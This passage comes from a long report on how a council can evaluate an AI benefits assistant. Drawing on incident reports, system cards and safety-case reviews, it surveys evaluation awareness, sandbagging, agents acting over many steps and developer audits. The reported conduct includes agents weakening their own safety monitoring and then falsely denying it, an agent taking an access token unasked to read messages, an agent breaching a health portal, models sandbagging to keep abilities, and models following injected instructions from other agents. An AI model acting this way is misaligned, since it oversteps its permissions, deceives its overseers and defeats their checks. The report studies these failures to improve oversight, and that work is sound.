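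Control questions are better than the random sample for finding a single repeated mistake. If an update gave the assistant the wrong savings limit for a benefit, and 1 enquiry in 200 depended on that limit, about 190 residents would get a wrong answer in a month. The random sample would have an 81% chance of raising an alarm, but only after specialists had marked it. The council's software could send the assistant a control question about the savings limit every morning, which would reveal the mistake on the first day. But the council can write control questions only for mistakes it has thought of, so it also needs the random sample.

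An alarm could also mean that the specialists have become stricter. To check, the council includes some answers from its original test in each month's sample and sees whether the specialists give them the same marks. If they do, the council moves to the 3,000-answer check in its contract. If most of the errors concern one benefit, it can send those enquiries to advisers the same day, without waiting for the result of the larger check.

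### Reporting incidents

A council that samples 2,000 answers leaves another 36,000 unread each month. Residents and advisers will notice some of the errors in the unread answers, and other councils may find faults that affect everyone who uses the product. The vendor needs to tell the council about these faults, and the developer may need to tell the vendor about some of them.

The EU and California require AI developers to report some serious incidents to the authorities, but not to customers. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The EU's voluntary 2025 code of practice sets deadlines for the first report, ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. The Act also has rules for high-risk systems, such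 as those that public bodies use to decide who qualifies for a benefit. A July 2026 amendment postponed these rules until at least December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

California's SB 53, as signed in September 2025, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition covers events such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model. It would not cover a wrong answer about housing benefit, and the law doesn't require developers to tell a council in England.

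OpenAI's disclosures in 2026 show how long an affected organisation may wait to learn of an incident. By 16 October the company had disclosed 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one June case, an agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

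A similar delay could do more harm in our council. If a fault doubled the assistant's error rate, residents would get about 340 extra seriously wrong answers in three months, compared with about 11 in the 72 hours the council's contract allows.

But the 72 hours start only when the vendor learns of an error. A vendor can avoid having to report errors by not looking for them, and even a careful company can find them months late, as Anthropic did with its models' break-ins. The council should ask the vendor to search its logs at least once a month for known kinds of failure, and to report when each incident happened and when it was discovered. A long gap between the two dates would suggest that the vendor's monitoring isn't working.

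The AI system may also interfere with the records. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that on 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one agent had then falsely denied doing so. Our assistant only answers questions, so it has far less opportunity to do this. A buyer whose AI system can change files or settings should keep a copy of the logs where the system can't reach them.

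Vendors often want to finish an investigation before they tell customers anything. The council can allow for this by asking for two reports. In the first, due within 72 hours, the vendor states only what went wrong, when it started and which enquiries it may affect. This gives the council enough information to send those enquiries to its advisers. The vendor then has 30 days to explain the cause and show that it has fixed the fault.

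## Where general-purpose models need new methods

The council has measured how well its assistant does its one job, but the model inside the assistant has many other uses. On the same afternoon, it may be planning lessons for a school, searching a company's records and looking for flaws in a bank's software. Two groups of researchers have considered what this means for assessment.

Hill and colleagues, who advise NICE, found few new kinds of problem. NICE already assesses treatments that work better in some hospitals than in others, and redesigned services that depend on local staff. It also has to make assumptions about how long the benefit of an immunotherapy will last. The new difficulty with general-purpose models is that this work assumes NICE can describe a product and hospitals will then use that same product. That is still true of software that only flags a suspected collapsed lung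 on an X-ray, but not of an assistant that can change under the same name. Hill and colleagues would keep HTA and add exact specifications and review triggers to deal with such changes.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the company that trained the model, because a correct finding about one product, however well described, can lead to a wrong conclusion about the company's risks. They call this an abstraction error. A developer may control its public chatbot well while its staff use a riskier model with wider permissions. Someone who steals a model can also run it without the filters that protect customers.

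The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different people. Hill and colleagues consider the patients of a health service that buys a product, while Brundage and colleagues consider anyone a leading developer could harm, including people who aren't its customers. Without auditing the developer, our council can find out how often its assistant misleads residents, but a low error rate is no evidence that the developer guards its models well.

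### Evidence from other uses

HTA bodies assess one use at a time. If a drug treats two diseases, they want evidence for each. Users of a general-purpose model can give it a new task by typing a sentence, so nobody can list all its uses in advance. Hill and colleagues warn that evidence from one use may not apply to another, even when the underlying system is the same, because the risks, costs and benefits can differ.

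One of their examples is software that helps a clinic decide which patients are urgent. At first it flags high-risk patients for a clinician to review. Later, someone configures it to prioritise appointments by itself and to let lower-risk cases skip the review. A study of the first arrangement would still be useful evidence of how well the software recognises urgent cases, but poor evidence of what happens when it misses one, because the clinician no longer reviews that case.

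The council can apply the same reasoning to its own plans. Evidence from one use also applies to whatever a second use has in common with it, but the council has to test whatever differs.

| New use | What carries over | What the council has to test |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits advice by phone | Evidence about the rules, documents and residents | Whether the software hears the question correctly, and whether residents follow a spoken answer |
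| Advice on school admissions | Some evidence about filters and refusals | Accuracy on a new set of rules, with a new definition of a serious error |
| Summaries of complaint letters for staff | Very little | Omissions, and whether staff still read the letters |

For a closely related use, the council could rate the old evidence down for indirectness and add a test the size of its 300-answer pilot. But the council can only test uses it knows about. Staff will find new ones, and a vendor that sells an "AI assistant" has no reason to discourage this. Hill and colleagues suggest restricting what the system can do, but this works better for actions, such as changing a record, than for conversation.

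### When a model recognises a test

Unlike a drug, a language model can often tell when it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this in 12 models, using 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. They asked each model whether a transcript came from a test. The AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's other models.

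A model that can recognize a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested when no one asks. Evaluators therefore also read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, and developers can look for signs in its internal activity that it recognizes a test. Li and colleagues cite two results from 2025. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary, reports the result of Anthropic's 2026 examination of the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview. The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which includes tests by Apollo Research, a company that looks for deception in AI models.

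| Model | Who looked, and where | How often they found signs of recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Apollo Research, in the model's reasoning | Up to a third of runs in one kind of test |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic, in what the model wrote | 20%, rising to 80% during training |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic, in internal activity | About 29% of transcripts |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo Research, in the model's reasoning | 41% at high effort, 51% at maximum effort |
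| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, in reasoning on simulated coding work | 9.6% of tasks |

The tests differed too much to rank the models by these figures. Figures from the models' written reasoning are also minimums, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

Some evaluators no longer trust their own results. Anthropic decided not to publish full results from one set of tests that gave Claude Haiku 4.5 chances to commit blackmail and attempt murder, because the model often remarked that it was being tested (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model for the same reason.

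Apollo's work on Astra is the clearest example of how a good result becomes weaker evidence when a model recognises that it is being tested. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs (17 of 10,000), compared with 36% (36 of 100) for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo had only three days for its tests, and Astra often recognised them as tests, so Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

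The rule of three can be adjusted to show the size of the problem. Take a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises a share r of n scenarios, only the remainder can reveal bad behaviour, and the upper bound for behaviour in real use becomes:

upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ (n × (1 − r))

For 3,000 scenarios without a failure, the bound is 0.1% if the model recognises none of them, 0.2% if it recognises half and 1% if it recognises nine in ten. If it recognises them all, there is no bound. Evaluators can't make this correction because they don't know what share of the scenarios the model recognises.

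Real models don't follow such a simple rule. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* cites an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed one of the internal signals of test recognition in Claude Opus 4.6. Misaligned behaviour increased only moderately. A model that recognises a test can also behave worse, if it decides that nothing in the test is real. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the exercise might be a simulation, but the institute couldn't yet tell how much this affected Astra's actions.

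The most promising remedy is to test models on real work. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each continue them with simulated tools, and flagged serious misbehaviour. Astra received 34 flags and Sol received 73. Astra still received about 57% fewer flags than Sol when OpenAI left out tasks in which either model had mentioned being in a test, which suggests that the improvement was at least partly real. The simulation wasn't perfect. When another model had to pick the real transcript from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart.

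Our council's silent-mode test did something similar, because it used enquiries from real residents. Whether the model recognises a test probably matters less there, since a model that has the wrong appeal deadline will give the wrong answer either way. The council should worry more about this when it checks claims that a model is honest or keeps to its limits. Real work is also a poor test of how a model handles rare emergencies, since past records may contain none.

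For those, evaluators still need invented scenarios, and they should report whether the model recognised the test alongside the result. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) did this in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, when they tested whether four models would sabotage safety research. But models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor did, and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. METR (2026), writing about GPT-5.6 Sol, warned that a sharp drop in bad behaviour in future models could make it more concerned, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. METR said that ordinary pre-release tests could not settle whether they had, because that would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

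### When testers don't try hard enough

A vendor has an incentive to try hard for a good score when a test shows what its product can do, but the incentive is reversed when failure is the reassuring result, as in a test of whether a model could plan a cyberattack. If the model fails, the testers learn only that it didn't succeed with the prompts, tools and time they gave it.

Even careful researchers can accidentally understate a model's ability. Earlier work on test recognition used the same five questions for every model, and those questions suited OpenAI's GPT-4.1. When Li and colleagues chose the best questions for each model separately, the AUC rose by up to 0.08, more than half the gap between the best and worst of their 12 models. The change made almost no difference for GPT-5.4, and nobody could have known beforehand which models the old questions would suit.

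Testers can reduce the problem by showing how the result changes as they try harder. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI plotted performance against the amount of reasoning the model did, instead of giving one score. If the line is still rising at the end, the test didn't reach the model's limit. OpenAI's card for Astra also includes results by number of attacks. With 15 attempts at each scenario, hidden instructions succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Ulurmak and Kurban want testers to fix the number of attempts in advance, so that nobody can stop when the results look good.

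A model may underperform on purpose during testing, which researchers call sandbagging, and more testing effort doesn't solve this. Apollo Research reports in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* that GPT-5 sometimes did this in test scenarios to avoid having abilities removed. OpenAI found that when testers told Astra to underperform, it could do so without its monitors detecting it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors look for sandbagging in a model's inner workings, but few outsiders have access to them. A buyer should therefore read "our testers couldn't make it do this" as a minimum estimate of what the model can do.

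### Agents that act over many steps

An error rate per answer suits an assistant that answers one question at a time better than an agent, which carries out a task in many steps with tools such as email or a database. If an agent takes 20 steps to process a change of address and makes a serious mistake in 0.3% of steps, it will make at least one serious mistake in about 5.8% of cases (1 − 0.997²⁰). This figure assumes that the steps are independent, but in practice an agent may correct an early mistake or build on it.

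Hill and colleagues describe a study of 500 virtual urgent-care visits in which several linked agents questioned the patient, wrote the notes and proposed a diagnosis and treatment before a clinician reviewed the case. If the first agent failed to ask about chest pain, the later ones would work from incomplete notes and could produce the wrong diagnosis even if each did its own part correctly.

Evaluators can count finished tasks instead of steps. OpenAI had its models carry out tasks in realistic workplace software and measured how often they took harmful actions the user hadn't intended, such as leaking data or making an unauthorised payment. The tasks were deliberately tricky, so the results don't predict how often such actions would occur in ordinary use.

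| Share of tasks with an unintended harmful outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Without instructions on when to ask for approval | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| With those instructions | 8.0% | 3.0% |

The instructions more than halved Sol's rate, so a buyer needs the result for an agent with the instructions it will have in use.

An agent can also reach a good outcome by unacceptable means. In OpenAI's simulation of coding work, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Without asking, Astra took an access token from a running service and used it to read messages. Someone who checked only whether the notifications had stopped would have missed this.

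If our council wanted an agent to update claims, it could make a copy of its database, fill it with invented residents and give the agent 1,000 tasks. Specialists would check the final records and the log of everything the agent opened or changed. At 30 minutes a task, this would take 500 hours, and finding no harm would rule out only rates of harm above 0.3%. The agent might also notice that the residents were invented. Testing one agent also wouldn't show what happens when it interacts with others. OpenAI set up a message board full of improper instructions that seemed to come from other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52% of runs, while Astra never did.

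### Harms outside the buyer's service

NICE considers effects on patients and on the health service's resources, and our council considers harm to its residents. Neither would count the harm to a power company if someone attacked it with the same model.

OpenAI says Astra is its first model to reach the company's Critical level for cyber ability. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. If our vendor built its assistant on Astra, the council would be one customer among millions. The danger would exist with or without the council's contract, so refusing to buy would protect almost nobody. Testing the assistant on benefits questions would not measure that danger, however many questions we used.

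Sampling also fails when a harm is very rare and very large. Suppose a developer claims that its model has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. By the rule of three, supporting that claim would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe, and the model will be obsolete long before then. Stelling and colleagues point out that industries such as aviation improved by learning from accidents, but some harms from AI could be irreversible or global and leave little chance to learn.

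Developers rarely commit to a figure that anyone could check. All 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without giving them a measurable meaning. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour "low", up from "very low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a change for the worse, but a buyer can't tell from these labels whether the risk has doubled or grown a hundredfold.

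#### Examining the developer

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft or tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. They checked this list against the 300 latest entries in the AI Incident Database and found that it covered every incident that involved a leading general-purpose system and caused very significant harm. They leave out slower changes, such as people losing skills they no longer practise.

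The auditors would examine the developer's models, its computing hardware and the way it makes decisions. They could find a large undisclosed training run in the hardware records, or learn from interviews that staff routinely ignore a written policy. Much of this isn't visible in the product. For example, before OpenAI released Astra, it restricted its own staff's use of the model and paused internal work that didn't meet its new safeguards. A customer couldn't have verified either step by testing Astra.

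Auditors can look for many gaps in how companies manage risk. Seven of the 12 companies in Stelling and colleagues' study scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero. A company that copied the best practice of its rivals on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so companies could improve a lot without inventing new practices.

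One audit could serve all of a developer's customers, including a council that could never inspect the company on its own. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do most of this work under government supervision, because most governments struggle to recruit and keep enough specialists. They make a convincing case for examining the company when the concern is theft, secret projects or catastrophic misuse. Their case is weaker as a criticism of product tests in general, since a well-run developer can still sell a model that makes mistakes about housing benefit. The deepest audits were also not yet feasible when they wrote.

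### Safety cases

When nobody can measure a risk directly, a developer can make a safety case, which is an argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer breaks this main claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Reviewers then look for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a step in the argument.

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims that its developers didn't intend. It concerned the use of Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company, and the argument ran roughly as follows:

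1. To do severe harm by scheming, the model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and basic situational awareness, meaning some understanding of what it is and where it is running.
2. Tests show that it lacks at least one of these.
3. Therefore it can't do severe harm by scheming.

The argument is sound if its first two steps are true, and it avoids the harder job of proving that the model has no bad aims. Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week on the safety case for three months. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) praised the case's clarity and Google DeepMind's decision to publish it, but found serious gaps.

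Google DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm", so the reviewers chose their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion. The company also hadn't specified whether the "model" included tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the company had used the safety case to make a decision or had written it only as research.

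The first step in Google DeepMind's reasoning was that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from doing severe harm, so a model would need similar skill. The reviewers disputed this by citing two accidents. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, causing estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the UK alone. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Both accidents required only access to an important system and a failure of normal checks, not stealth.

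The CrowdStrike example is good because a scheming model with that kind of access might need to deceive its overseers only once. Knight Capital is a weaker example because its losses were less than half the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. Neither accident involved anyone with a hidden aim, so they show that ordinary oversight can fail, but not how easily a scheming model would get past it.

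On the second step, the reviewers judged that the tests gave moderate support to the narrow claim that the model did poorly on those tasks, but only weak support to the more important claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. Google DeepMind hadn't shown that the model wasn't sandbagging. The reviewers also agreed with Brundage and colleagues that product tests aren't enough for such a high-stakes decision, and wanted evidence about how the company develops and oversees its models. They had little contact with Google DeepMind, which may have had answers to some of these points.

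Their review is similar to what an external assessment group does for NICE, but the documents under review work differently.

| | Company evidence in an HTA | Safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the question | The HTA body, in its scope | Usually the developer, in its main claim |
| What the company tries to show | That the product is better value than current practice | That the risk is below an acceptable limit |
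| Main evidence | Studies that measure benefits and harms | Tests, technical documents and reasoning about how harm could happen |
| What a gap does | Lowers certainty about the outcome it affects | Can undermine the whole conclusion |
| What reviewers look for | Bias, missing studies and poor comparisons | Counterexamples and routes to harm that the developer overlooked |

A safety case would benefit in particular from the HTA rule that an outside body sets the question to be assessed. If a government institute or a group of buyers defined the main claim, a developer couldn't leave "severe harm" undefined or choose a use that was easy to defend.

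#### A small safety case for the council

The council can use the same method for rare, catastrophic errors that it couldn't afford to test for directly. It might claim that the assistant won't cause a family to lose its home, because questions about eviction go to an adviser. Suppose residents ask 400 such questions a month. The council sends 500 realistic test questions about eviction, many of them vaguely worded, and all of them go to an adviser. The upper bound on the share that would reach the assistant instead is 0.6%, or 2.4 real questions a month. If the assistant gave a dangerous answer to 1 in 100 of those, it would do so at most about once every three and a half years. This estimate requires 500 test questions, while a direct test would have needed 88,000 marked answers.

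A good reviewer would question the 1 in 100 figure, because a question vague enough to get past the routing may also be one that the assistant misunderstands. If the assistant answered half of these questions dangerously, it would give 1.2 dangerous answers a month, close to the 1.36 that would cancel the whole gain from buying it. The council should therefore collect the questions that come closest to getting past the routing and test the assistant on them.

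### Who can check which claims

A buyer can now sort a developer's or vendor's claims by who is able to check them.

| Claim | Who can check it | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant makes fewer serious errors than our staff | The buyer | Real enquiries and specialists to mark the answers |
| The agent keeps to its permissions in our work | The buyer | A copy of the records and a full log |
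| Skilled attackers rarely get past the safeguards | Buyers together, or a government institute | Expert testers and many attempts |
| The model gives no real help to someone making a weapon | A government institute or specialist evaluator | Secret material and a model without its filters |
| The developer protects its models from theft | Auditors inside the company | Documents, interviews and security tests |
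| The model behaves the same when it is sure nobody is testing it | Nobody yet | A reliable way to detect unspoken recognition |
| The model has no dangerous ability that the tests missed | Nobody yet | Proof that no better method would bring one out |
| The risk of catastrophe is "low" | Nobody yet | A defined limit and a tested way to estimate the risk |

The boundaries can move as buyers pool their tests and auditors get deeper access. There can also be some evidence even where the answer is "Nobody yet". For example, OpenAI's simulation with real coding tasks provides some evidence about how Astra behaves in ordinary use, though it can't establish how the model would behave in every setting.

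Our council shouldn't let a claim from the last three rows make up for a poor result on the council's own test. If two vendors do equally well on that test, the council can ask each developer for the argument behind such claims and the names of any outsiders who have tried to find flaws in it.
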